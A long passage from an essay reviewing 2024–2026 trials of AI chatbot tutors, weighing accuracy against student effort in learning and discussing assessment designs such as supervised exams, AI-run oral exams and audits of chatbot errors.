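A practice score earned with a chatbot measures the student and the chatbot together. A student who copies every answer gets the chatbot's score, which is about 50% with the plain chatbot the Turkish students used and 100% with one that makes no mistakes. Greater accuracy can therefore raise practice scores even if nobody learns more. The Turkish students also misjudged their own progress. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less, and those with the tutor version wrongly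 believed they had done significantly better on the test.

The plain chatbot may have lowered test scores because students let it do the work, and many simply asked for the answer. But it also often used a wrong method, and students who learned that method would have done badly on the test however hard they worked.

The tutor version addressed both problems at once, because it gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions. It also included input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. To separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that freely gave correct answers and another that gave hints but was often wrong.

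The first of those would be especially useful to test now because it resembles what a student gets from a strong general chatbot. An effort-first critic would expect it to lower test scores at least as much as the plain Turkish version did, since copying from it works better, while an accuracy-first critic would expect much of the harm to disappear.

In the trial, correct solutions and hints were not enough to improve test scores. The reason is unclear, but Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

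### The same facts in a different form

Researchers can also study this question by keeping the facts the same and changing how people receive them. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of them, participants learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or an ordinary web search. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, some of the tests gave both groups identical facts, so chatbot errors could not have caused any difference between the groups in those tests.

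The people who used a chatbot still reported shallower knowledge. They felt less invested in the advice they wrote about the topic, and that advice was sparser and less original. The same thing happened when the chatbot's summaries came with web links. Melumad and Yun argue that people deepen their knowledge by finding sources and fitting them together, and that a summary spares them this work.

These experiments are good evidence that people can learn different amounts from the same correct facts. They are weaker evidence about tutoring, because the researchers judged depth of learning from people's own reports and the advice they wrote, and did not test whether people could solve problems. A summary is also more like an encyclopedia entry than a lesson, since it gives the reader nothing to try.

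In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) had ChatGPT solve algebra and statistics problems and used its worked solutions as hints in an online tutoring program. About a third of the solutions were wrong, and they dropped those problems from the experiment, so no learner saw the errors.

They then recruited 274 adults online. One group could see ChatGPT's hints while practising, another could see hints written by human tutors, and a third had no hints but could ask for the answer. From the first test to the last, the ChatGPT group improved by 17 percentage points, the human-hint group by 11.6 and the group without hints by 1.9. The difference between the ChatGPT and human-hint groups could easily be due to chance.

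The ChatGPT group's gain looks larger partly because that group started lower. Its scores rose from 43.5% to 60.5%, while the human-hint group's rose from 53.5% to 65.1%. These gains were 30% and 25% of the possible improvement. More of the ChatGPT group happened to be assigned college algebra, the subject with the lowest starting scores.

Corrected AI explanations can therefore teach about as well as human ones. But no group saw the uncorrected hints, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the errors would have done. Pardos and Bhandari advised against using ChatGPT as a teacher unless its error rate was near zero. They suggested that designers could otherwise present it as an "imperfect robot" or a peer, much as Weijers and colleagues later did with their AI Peer.

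### LearnLM and human tutors

In the trial that Google and Eedi ran in five UK schools, nearly all the help was factually correct. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, worked through short units of multiple-choice maths questions. A student who got the first question of a unit wrong received a pre-written hint about that mistake, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a human tutor checked every message. The student then tried the question again.

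| Help received | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students with human tutors did 26 points better than students given hints when they retried a question right after getting help, but only 4.5 points better on the next unit. Success right after help therefore poorly predicts how much students can use later, even when the help is accurate. The hints were carefully written for common misconceptions, so errors in them are unlikely to explain why the students who received them did worst.

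LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit is uncertain. The researchers' 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and they put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. If the lead is real, greater accuracy probably didn't cause it, since experienced maths tutors seldom get school maths wrong. The tutors praised LearnLM's questions, and some said they had learned new ways of teaching from them.

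The human tutors' changes to LearnLM's drafts also suggest that an accurate tutor can still misjudge pace and tone. Of the drafts they edited or rewrote, they changed 44.3% to adjust the pace and 19.5% to adjust the persona or tone. One tutor described LearnLM trying to "dig a little deeper" with a student who had the right answer and wanted to leave. The tutors made these changes before students saw the messages, so the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* tested LearnLM and a human tutor working together, and doesn't show how much students would have learned from LearnLM alone.

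### When students do not ask for help

The Khanmigo study that Barshay reported, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, the study randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included some practice software without a chatbot.

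The grades with Khanmigo scored about 0.06 standard deviations higher over a school year, or 0.08 higher in the second year. A gain of 0.08 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. Some students left the remedial sessions as they improved, and Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a student who took part for the whole second year gained 0.14. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.14 is the number to "anchor on".

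That is a reasonable estimate for the whole programme, but it doesn't show what Khanmigo contributed. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the conclusion that the chatbot added little is based on separate research into Khan Academy's exercises. That research predicts gains of about the same size without AI.

Students also used Khanmigo little. Nearly all tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat points out that students had to ask Khanmigo for help themselves.

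Students used Khanmigo so little that greater accuracy could not have made much difference. Suppose it misled students in 10% of the sessions in which they consulted it, and an update cut this to 5%. The update would prevent a misleading reply in fewer than 1% of the sessions in which the median student made a mistake.

The trial offers no evidence that errors discouraged students from using the chatbot, though they might have discouraged some. Oreopoulos and Low mention habit and reluctance to ask for help as more likely reasons for low use. In January 2026 Khan Academy set the chat window to open automatically, but students didn't message the chatbot more often.

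Use was low elsewhere too. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Increasing use may not be enough, though. Oreopoulos and Low mention an experiment in which human tutors persuaded children to use a literacy platform more, but the children's achievement did not improve.

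### Help that begins with a mistake

In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor that led students through a problem as soon as they made a mistake. More than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district used NUMI, a maths practice program built for the experiment, for one lesson of about 50 minutes. Half of them had the tutor. The others saw a worked solution instead, which also gave them correct information, but they could skim it and move on.

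The researchers also varied when students could move on to the next exercise. Some had to get three questions right in a row, which the researchers called mastery, while the others could move on sooner. A week later, everyone answered two questions on material they had practised and two on material they had not.

Without AI, the mastery rule made students complete 4.62 more questions in the first exercise, but they answered only 1.23 more correctly, about a quarter of the extra questions. The rule also raised the share who got three right in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but on its own it did not improve test scores a week later. Students can get three right in a row by guessing or by getting used to a type of question.

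The AI tutor slowed students down. They completed fewer questions but were more likely to get the next one right after a mistake. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the easier of the two practised questions. The difference was only marginally significant, although about as large as the benefit of the practice itself. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that the advantage didn't extend to harder problems. Oreopoulos said the result gave "at least some hints" of positive value compared with no AI.

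A smaller experiment kept the correct solution the same for everyone and varied what happened after a mistake. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem. The adults then tried three harder problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing had to enclose a rectangular yard except for a 10-foot gate, so if the sides are *x* and *y*, the equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

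After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also got a general explanation, and a third got both plus an AI-written account of their own mistake. The fourth group talked to an AI tutor that had the correct equation but asked questions instead of revealing it. In one conversation, a participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked about the perimeter without a gate, then whether the gate took up the whole side, and the participant worked out the right equation.

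The people who had answered the tutor's questions scored nine percentage points higher on an immediate test of the skills they had practised than those who had read explanations. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations and only just reached statistical significance. The people who had answered questions did no better on problems that went beyond those skills.

The explanations, even the personal ones, did not reliably help more than the correct equation alone. This does not fit the expectation that more correct information produces more learning. In Pardos and Bhandari's experiment, by contrast, people who could get only the bare answer improved very little. One possible reason for the difference is that Asher and colleagues showed the equation only after people had tried the problem, whereas Pardos and Bhandari's participants could ask for the answer and paste it in.

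The tutor's group also had the advantage of more time, spending 13.3 minutes on the three problems while the others spent about seven. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems. But people who worked with the tutor found the session less frustrating, so they might be more willing to keep practising.

### Withholding answers

An experiment in Berlin gives a reason to doubt that a tutor should always limit its help, a conclusion the Turkish trial could suggest. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Some had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, some got the same tutor after ten minutes of reading, and some had only the text. Nobody had the tutor or the textbook during the test.

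Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it, while students who had to wait for it gained no significant benefit. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant. The researchers had expected the delay to help, because it would make students read first. Students who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor became available, whereas the others gradually asked more as they read.

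The tutor was the same in both groups, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The Berlin students also had less opportunity than the Turkish students to hand over their work, because they were reading a text to prepare for questions they hadn't seen, while the Turkish students had practice problems that a chatbot could do for them. The benefits were concentrated among students who said they were less inclined to procrastinate or seek distraction, so other students may need more structure.

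Withholding answers can also reduce students' effort. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a change to Khanmigo's instructions that made it give away the final answer 85.5% less often. Students' cognitive engagement also fell, apparently because more of them kept passively seeking the answer, and a count of withheld answers alone would have missed this decline.

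What students ask a tutor for may matter more than whether it can answer. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite research on programming classes in which students who asked a chatbot for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked for solutions did not. This is only a correlation, and the students who asked for explanations may have been keener to begin with.

### Large gains and large losses

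Two other trials from 2026 had much larger effects than Khanmigo, in opposite directions. *Measuring the Impact of Learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Teachers led the sessions, and stronger students gained the most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

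If scores follow a bell curve, the first result would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile, and the second would move one down to about the 36th. A difference in the tutors' accuracy could in principle contribute to this gap, but so could differences in the students' ages, the subjects and what the students would have done without the tutor. Final grades also often include coursework, so they measure something different from an unaided maths test.

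Results from earlier trials vary too. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students learned roughly twice as much from a lesson with an AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course as from an active classroom session. A maths tutor on WhatsApp, used twice a week in school time, raised scores in Ghanaian schools by about 0.36 standard deviations. But Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley made students more engaged without teaching them significantly more than reading did in the short term.

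Averages hide most of this variation. *The calculator analogy* cites four reviews from 2025 that found positive average effects on achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models and found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations in theoretical knowledge. But it estimates that the result of a new trial would probably fall between a loss of 0.81 and a gain of 1.88, so a school that knew only the average could not tell whether its own chatbot would help or harm.

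The studies with better results have some features in common. In Ghana and Sierra Leone, students used the tutor during organised sessions, which addressed the problem of students never opening it. In the NUMI and fencing experiments, students had to attempt a problem before the tutor led them through their mistake, so they could not begin by asking for the answer. Matching the difficulty of practice problems to each student may also help. The Hechinger Report describes a five-month high-school trial of a tutor that did this, developed by Angel Chung, a doctoral student. Students whose problems adapted to them did better on an unaided final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

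None of these features guarantees success. Khanmigo's sessions were organised too, and the Turkish tutor gave hints without improving test scores. The pattern also comes from a few trials that differ in many other ways, but it fits the LearnLM result, where a conversation about a mistake helped more than an accurate hint.

### How far the trials test accuracy

Most of these researchers either compared students who had equally accurate help or did not report how accurate the help was. The table leaves out trials where the accuracy of the help is unclear in every group.

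| Study | What differed between groups | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints, supplied solutions and teacher input | Large, but combined with the other changes |
| Melumad and Yun | Summary or web links | None where the facts were identical |
| Pardos and Bhandari | AI or human hints | Little or none after checking |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Hint, human tutor or supervised AI | Probably very small |
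| Asher and colleagues | Explanations or questions | Same correct solution supplied to all |
| Fischer and colleagues | When the tutor was available | None expected, as the tutor was the same |

These studies cannot show that accuracy is unimportant, because most of them hardly varied it. They do show that results differ a good deal among students who all have accurate help, so something else must also affect learning.

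The experiments with planted errors did vary accuracy. The lower practice scores in Li and colleagues' experiment suggest that accuracy matters, but the experiment included no unaided test. Steinbach and colleagues compared accurate feedback only with feedback that was wrong at least half the time.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combined earlier studies, found that students did not learn significantly more with ChatGPT-4 than with ChatGPT-3.5, although ChatGPT-4 is better at reasoning. The review suggests that the teaching tasks seldom needed the newer model's abilities. If both models could already answer the questions, they were about equally accurate on those tasks. The studies also differed in their students and courses, which could hide a real difference between the models.

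Researchers have seldom directly measured whether people learn from AI tutors. Adak and colleagues examined about 88 studies of tutoring with language models, published up to August 2026. Seventy-seven evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only ten directly measured whether people learned, and only one measured whether they could apply what they learned to something new or still remembered it later. Many of the studies never set out to measure learning, so the low numbers reflect a gap in the research rather than failures. Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors do teach under certain conditions.

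Adak and colleagues also describe research showing that models tuned to give direct answers can complete tasks well but teach badly. One study found that training a model on conversations between tutors and students made it less factually accurate. A developer may therefore have to give up a little accuracy for better teaching, and a school that ranked tools only by error rate would choose the wrong one if the better teaching outweighed the lost accuracy.

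Researchers could isolate the effect of accuracy with a simple experiment based on Bastani and colleagues' tutor. They could give two groups of students the same chatbot with the same hints, but supply the correct solutions to only one group's chatbot. The other chatbot would make errors on its own, so researchers wouldn't have to plant any. An unaided test some weeks later would show whether students had learned more from the more accurate version.

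Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the solutions cut the error rate from 10% to 2% and this raised test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. With students assigned individually and no adjustment for their earlier scores, the researchers would need about 6,300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, about 400 in each group would be enough. The NUMI experiment shows that researchers can recruit thousands of students for a single lesson, but it would be much harder to keep that many using a tutor for a term.

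## What each view implies for assessment

Neither teachers nor researchers who run trials can use work done with a chatbot to judge what students have learned. The three views require different evidence, which a question from a unit on Newton's laws can illustrate. A 2-kilogram book lies on a table, and gravity pulls it down with a force of about 20 newtons. How hard does the table push up, and why?

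A book weighing 20 newtons rests on a table, which pushes up on it with 20 newtons. The book isn't accelerating, so by Newton's second law (total force equals mass times acceleration) the forces on it must cancel out. Many students give the right number but explain it by the third law, which says that if one object pushes or pulls another, the second pushes or pulls the first equally hard. That explanation is wrong because the two forces in a third-law pair act on different objects, such as the Earth's pull on the book and the book's pull on the Earth, while the book's weight and the table's push both act on the book.

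The mistake leads to a wrong answer if the table is in a lift accelerating upwards at 2 metres per second squared. The total force on the book is then 2 × 2 = 4 newtons upwards, so the table has to push with 24 newtons. A student who thinks the third law keeps the book's weight and the table's push equal will still answer 20.

### Looking for false beliefs

A teacher who puts accuracy first wants to know which false beliefs students hold at the end of the unit, and tests the students without a chatbot. A question that asks only for a numerical answer would miss the mistake about Newton's third law. A better question asks students to choose among several explanations, with each wrong one matching a common misconception, as in the mechanics test that Weijers and colleagues used for their AI Peer trial.

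The teacher should also let students answer "I don't know". Suppose two students each get six out of ten questions right. One leaves the remaining four blank, and the other answers them confidently but wrongly. They get the same mark, but only the second has four false beliefs to unlearn. The teacher can record wrong answers and blanks separately, and should go through the wrong options afterwards, since students sometimes remember them as true.

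On this view, markers of written work should check sources. If thirty students each write an essay citing five sources, and each source takes four minutes to check, checking them all would take ten hours. Checking two sources per essay, chosen at random, would take four hours and give a 40% chance of catching a student who cited one source invented by a chatbot.

### Whether tests of understanding resist AI

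Herman and Lara-Steidel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence on Campus*, argue that AI has exposed an existing flaw in university assessment, most of which measures knowledge and is therefore easy to complete with AI. AI can help a student develop understanding, but they argue that it can neither provide understanding nor give the appearance of it without effort from the student. They therefore outline ways to design tests of understanding that are compatible with tools such as ChatGPT.

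In Faculty Focus, Lydia Elliott, who directs faculty development at a medical college in Illinois, lists tasks with a similar purpose. Students explain their written work aloud, respond to unfamiliar cases and justify their decisions.

Herman and Lara-Steidel's claim that a chatbot can't simply give students understanding fits the trials in which students copied answers and learned little. Their separate claim about appearances doesn't hold for work that students do unsupervised with the models of late 2026. A student can paste in the question about the book, ask what would change in a lift, and hand in a clear and correct explanation of both without reading it. The best models now solve research problems in physics, so asking a harder question wouldn't help much.

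Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, describes a take-home exam that Roberto Serrano allowed in an advanced mathematical economics course at Brown University. The average score was 96, compared with the 60s to 80s in earlier years, and nearly half the students got 100. When Serrano and the teaching assistants gave the exam to ChatGPT, it solved one problem with an odd, convoluted proof, although a direct one was available. Many students had used the same convoluted proof. Extra time at home might have raised the scores, but it wouldn't explain why so many students chose that proof.

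Some evidence still suggests that language models answer some kinds of question better than others. *AI-Assisted Assessment and Instruction in Higher Education* reports that they do best at remembering, understanding and applying, and less well at higher-order work. This gives little support to Herman and Lara-Steidel, because it puts "understanding" among the things models do best. The word means less here than it does for philosophers, since in the classification teachers commonly use, a student shows understanding by explaining or summarising an idea. But many exam questions meant to test understanding require exactly that.

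Supervision does more than the choice of question to keep AI out. A student in a supervised room can neither get an explanation of the lift from AI nor look up the third law, so a test of knowledge is as secure there as a test of understanding. Herman and Lara-Steidel's argument gives no reason to expect tests of understanding to work unsupervised, but it is still a good reason to test understanding, because supervised time is limited and schools should use it for what they most want students to learn.

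### Finding the chatbot's mistake

A thinking-first teacher might show the class a chatbot's answer that the table pushes up with 20 newtons "by Newton's third law". Students would then identify the error in the explanation, correct it and describe a situation in which it would give the wrong number. This tests more than the original question because a student can't earn full marks just by answering 20.

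The results from the Purdue algorithms course suggest that critique tasks can replace some ordinary exercises, though the experiment didn't test how well those tasks measure a student's judgement.

These tasks become less useful as models make fewer mistakes. To find an error for the class, a teacher has to read about ten solutions if the chatbot gets one in ten wrong, and about a hundred if it gets one in a hundred wrong. The Purdue researchers could find problems that ChatGPT-4o consistently failed, but a school physics teacher may now struggle to find any that a leading model consistently fails. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, also thinks obvious AI mistakes are becoming rarer (Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*).

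Asking students to check whatever solutions the chatbot produces for mistakes also makes the task easy to pass without thinking. If only 1% of the solutions contain an error, a student who always answers "no mistake" will be right 99% of the time.

Teachers can solve both problems by planting errors. If five of ten solutions are wrong, a student who guesses will classify about five correctly, so most of the marks should go to identifying and correcting the faulty step. But at home, a student can ask another chatbot to find the mistake, and a model that is better at physics will probably be better at this too. A critique task that counts towards a grade therefore needs supervision as much as an ordinary exam does.

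The thinking-first view would still apply if the chatbot never made a mistake, because students can practise the same kind of reasoning on true statements. For example, a teacher can give students the true statement that a table pushes up on a book with 20 newtons and ask when it would stop being true. Students might mention an accelerating lift, a second book on top of the first, or a hand pressing down.

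### Records of how students worked

Teachers can also ask to see drafts, notes or conversations with a chatbot. These records help a teacher give advice, but they are weak evidence of who did the work, because a chatbot can write a series of drafts as easily as a finished essay. AI detection software doesn't solve the problem. Curtin University in Australia disabled its AI detector from January 2026 and advises staff against banning AI in unsupervised work because they can't reliably detect its use.

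Even a genuine record can be hard to interpret. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a student asked about the roots of a complex number, received a complete worked solution, and then typed in two roots. Neagu and colleagues suggest that the student may have been checking independent work against the solution, but the conversation doesn't show how the student found the roots. Similarly, a student who demands the answer to the lift question may have made no effort or may have spent an hour on it with pencil and paper, and the chat would look the same.

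Borcherds has stopped marking homework for correctness and gives credit for handing it in on time. Borcherds argues that marking for correctness encourages students to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty". The change removes one reason to cheat, but completed homework doesn't show effort either, and Borcherds admits that the new approach is "not a very good system". A teacher who puts effort first could accept it as a way to encourage practice, as long as the school checks in some other way what students learned from that practice.

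### Defending work aloud

In an oral exam, a teacher can ask why the table pushes up with 20 newtons and then ask about the lift. A student who memorised the first explanation without understanding it will probably struggle with the second question. Follow-up questions can also help a student who understands the physics but explained it badly the first time.

Time is the main obstacle to oral and interactive assessment. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about assessment in computing, calls scale the most consistent objection. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, mention a report that examining forty students took twenty hours. At that rate, a course of 300 would take 150 hours.

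Human examiners are also inconsistent. Challen and Zilles cite a British medical exam in which the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In another study, 28 people who graded programming work with the same marking scheme agreed hardly more than they would have by chance.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, tried to reduce the cost of oral exams by having AI ask the questions and mark the answers. Their students at New York University had handed in thoughtful analyses of their projects, but many couldn't explain a single decision when questioned in class. For the final exam, a voice chatbot asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. Three language models marked the transcript independently, read one another's marks and reasons, and revised their own marks.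 Seventy-three students took the exam in two cohorts.

They estimate that a 30-minute exam costs about $3.40 per student at the voice service's full price, compared with about $25 for two human graders. The estimate excludes the four to eight hours they spent writing each new exam and its marking scheme, although a human examiner would have to do similar work.

The three models' marks became much more consistent after discussion. The share of criteria on which all three gave the same mark rose from 29% to 74% in the first cohort and from 49% to 86% in the second. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because the discussion could have led the models to the same mistake. The instructor's own marks for the first cohort were closest to those of the most lenient model, but after reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their deductions.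 Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that this check was informal and that they still need experts to mark the transcripts blind.

The exam had faults. In the first cohort, the chatbot asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, and it interrupted students who paused to think. When told to choose a case at random, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, so early students could have told later ones which case to expect. The researchers then had ordinary software choose the case, and a program that checked for multiple questions helped reduce the share of turns containing them to 11%.

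About two-thirds of the students who answered surveys thought the exam tested their actual understanding, but 83% in the first cohort and 63% in the second found it more stressful than a written exam. Students took it at home and recorded themselves with a webcam. The recording may discourage cheating, but a school that wanted to rule out help from a second AI would need to supervise students in person.

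Challen and Zilles tested a cheaper typed version that cost about 27 cents per attempt. The AI program that talked to the student had no access to the model answers, so it was less likely to give them away. A second program tracked the student's progress against the marking scheme and told the first what to ask next. Eleven students on a course about AI made 41 attempts, none of which affected their grades.

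The program gave the top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts it graded, but a different model that read the finished transcripts gave it to only two. The program had given too much credit for points that students made only after its questions prompted them. In the Newton unit, a student who says unprompted that the table must push harder in the lift deserves full credit. If the examiner first has to ask which of the two forces must be bigger, part of the reasoning has come from the examiner. The NYU exam may have the same problem, since Fortune (2026) reports that the exam's chatbot gives clues to students who stumble.

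Human judgement wasn't a firm standard either. Challen and Zilles each regraded the same ten transcripts and agreed on only six. They disagreed partly about whether to average a student's marks or base the grade on the weakest part, which a school could settle in advance.

Oral exams can also reward the wrong skill. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that marking fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) warns that universities may reward students for speaking well without helping them learn to do so. One international student at NYU found expressing ideas in English under pressure harder than knowing the material.

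Communication counted for a fifth of the marks in the NYU exam, as did each of the other four criteria. That may be reasonable for future product managers, who have to defend their decisions to colleagues. A physics teacher would find it harder to justify. They could give no marks for delivery and let students draw the forces or type their answers.

### Testing later and in a new situation

An effort-first teacher has the most reason to delay assessment, because the Eedi trial showed that success right after help may not last. The teacher might therefore ask the lift question three weeks after the unit and have students answer it without AI or notes.

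The question also has to be new to the students, because a class that has already practised with lifts can repeat the method without seeing why it works. The teacher could instead ask about someone standing on bathroom scales in a fairground ride that speeds up as it drops. The scales push up with less force than the person's weight, because the total force must point downwards.

A student who answers such a question wrongly may never have understood the second law, may have forgotten it, or may remember it but not think to use it, as happened in the tumour experiment. A teacher can separate these cases by collecting the first answers and then giving a hint, such as a reminder to compare the two forces on the person. Students who succeed only after the hint know some of the physics but need more practice at recognising where it applies.

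Delaying a test makes it harder to attribute the result to the chatbot, since students may have revised with a parent or learned from a later lesson. A school that wants to know whether a particular tool worked therefore needs a comparison group that had the same later lessons. Grading doesn't require one, because a grade should reflect what the student knows now.

### Secure and open assessment at Sydney

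Under all three views, schools need some supervised testing, but no school has the resources to supervise every piece of work. The University of Sydney (2024) announced a "two-lane approach" that divides assessments into secure and open ones, and planned to introduce it fully in the second semester of 2025. Students complete secure assessments in person under supervision. In open assessments, they can use any relevant tool, including AI.

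Under *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, University of Sydney staff can't ban or restrict AI in open work. In a secure assessment, the examiner decides whether to allow it, and supervisors must be able to control phones and wearables such as smart glasses and earpieces. Because this supervision is costly and intrusive, the university wants secure assessments planned across a whole degree and held at important stages, not left to each course.

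Sydney's students made more than 2.2 million assessment submissions in 2024. There were over 220,000 formal exam sittings and over 67,000 in-semester test sittings. Supervising every submission would have required several times as much supervised testing as the university already ran.

The scheme can combine open and secure assessment in one project. A student might use AI to prepare a presentation for the open part, then answer questions about it in a separate secure assessment. In a physics course, students could use chatbots freely for practice problems on Newton's laws and for critique tasks. The book and lift questions could then appear in a supervised exam at the end of the year. Holding the exam then would also provide the delay that effort-first teachers want.

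An accuracy-first teacher would object that the end of the year is too late to discover that half the class misunderstands the third law. Short, unaided quizzes in class could catch the mistake earlier. They need little security if they don't count towards a grade, because students gain almost nothing by cheating.

Other institutions are taking a similar approach. From January 2027, UNSW, another university in Sydney, will require secure assessment of what students should have learned by the end of their degree. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that England's higher-education regulator expects universities to make assessments secure, which in many cases will mean testing without AI.

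A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) thinks paper exams are a poor test of students' skills. The objection is serious if graduates will use AI throughout their working lives. But supervised exams don't have to be on paper or ban AI. An examiner at Sydney could let students use a chatbot under supervision and assess how well they question its answers.

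Supervised exams can also be hard on students. IT之家's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese report on Australian universities, describes complaints at the University of Queensland about oral exams at night and at weekends. A teacher at the Australian National University feared that a rushed return to in-person exams would harm disabled students and those who care for relatives. Planning a few secure assessments well in advance should reduce these problems, but a student who can't attend at the set time will still need an equally secure alternative.

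### Auditing a chatbot's errors

Schools can use the same physics questions to evaluate a chatbot. An accuracy-first school would ask the chatbot about the book and the lift many times in different words, and count the wrong answers and explanations. The school should also submit students' work, to find errors in how the chatbot assesses it. If a student writes "20 newtons, because of the third law", a good tutor should accept the number and correct the reason. If a student writes "24 newtons in the lift, because the total force must be upwards", the tutor should accept both.

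Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If a school checks 100 replies and finds no errors, its chatbot might still be wrong about 3% of the time, since a chatbot with that error rate would give 100 correct replies in a row about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The school would need about 300 replies without an error to be equally confident that the rate was below 1%. It should also repeat the audit when the company changes the model.

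### Rating how a chatbot teaches

An accurate reply can still be unhelpful, so researchers also ask experts to rate whether a chatbot detects the student's mistake, locates it and suggests a useful next step. These ratings matter most to thinking-first educators, who want to know whether a chatbot responds to a student's reasoning.

In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues had two experts rate 249 exchanges between the chatbot CodeHelp and students on a university programming course. CodeHelp most easily met the criteria for accurate guidance and correct next steps. It had the most difficulty identifying the student's mistake and locating it in the code. An audit that counted only false statements would therefore have tested something the chatbot did comparatively well.

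Shin and colleagues didn't simply average the ratings, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and some raters are stricter. Their model estimates the chance that a rater will say a reply meets a criterion. Leaving aside what the student asked and how much information the student supplied, it is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = quality of the reply − difficulty of the criterion − strictness of the rater

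Here *p* is the chance of a favourable rating. Suppose a reply has a quality of 1. On a criterion of difficulty 0, a rater of average strictness (0) would approve it 73% of the time, and a rater with a strictness of 1 would approve it 50% of the time. If the criterion had a difficulty of 2, the average rater would approve it 27% of the time. Two schools could therefore give the same chatbot very different average scores if they used different raters or criteria. In this study the two raters were about equally strict, so the difficulty of the criteria mattered much more.

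Expert ratings take a lot of time, so some researchers train language models to do the rating. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested models that rated tutors' replies in maths conversations on four questions: whether the tutor recognised that there was a mistake, located it, gave useful guidance and made clear what to do next. The models answered each question with "yes", "no" or "to some extent".

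They measured success with a score that gives equal weight to each of the three ratings and reaches 1 if the model always agrees with the human raters. This is stricter than counting correct ratings, because nearly 78% of the human ratings for recognising a mistake fell into one category. A model that always chose that category would be right nearly 78% of the time but score only about 0.29. The best systems scored 0.77 for recognising mistakes and between 0.67 and 0.69 on the other three questions. Ratings from these systems could help a developer find weak replies among thousands, but they are too unreliable to show which of two similarly good tutors is better.

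None of the four questions directly covers whether the tutor's statements are true. A chatbot could correctly identify that a student had misused the third law and then give clear but false guidance. A school that relies on these ratings still needs to audit the tutor's statements for errors.

### When students ignore the guidance

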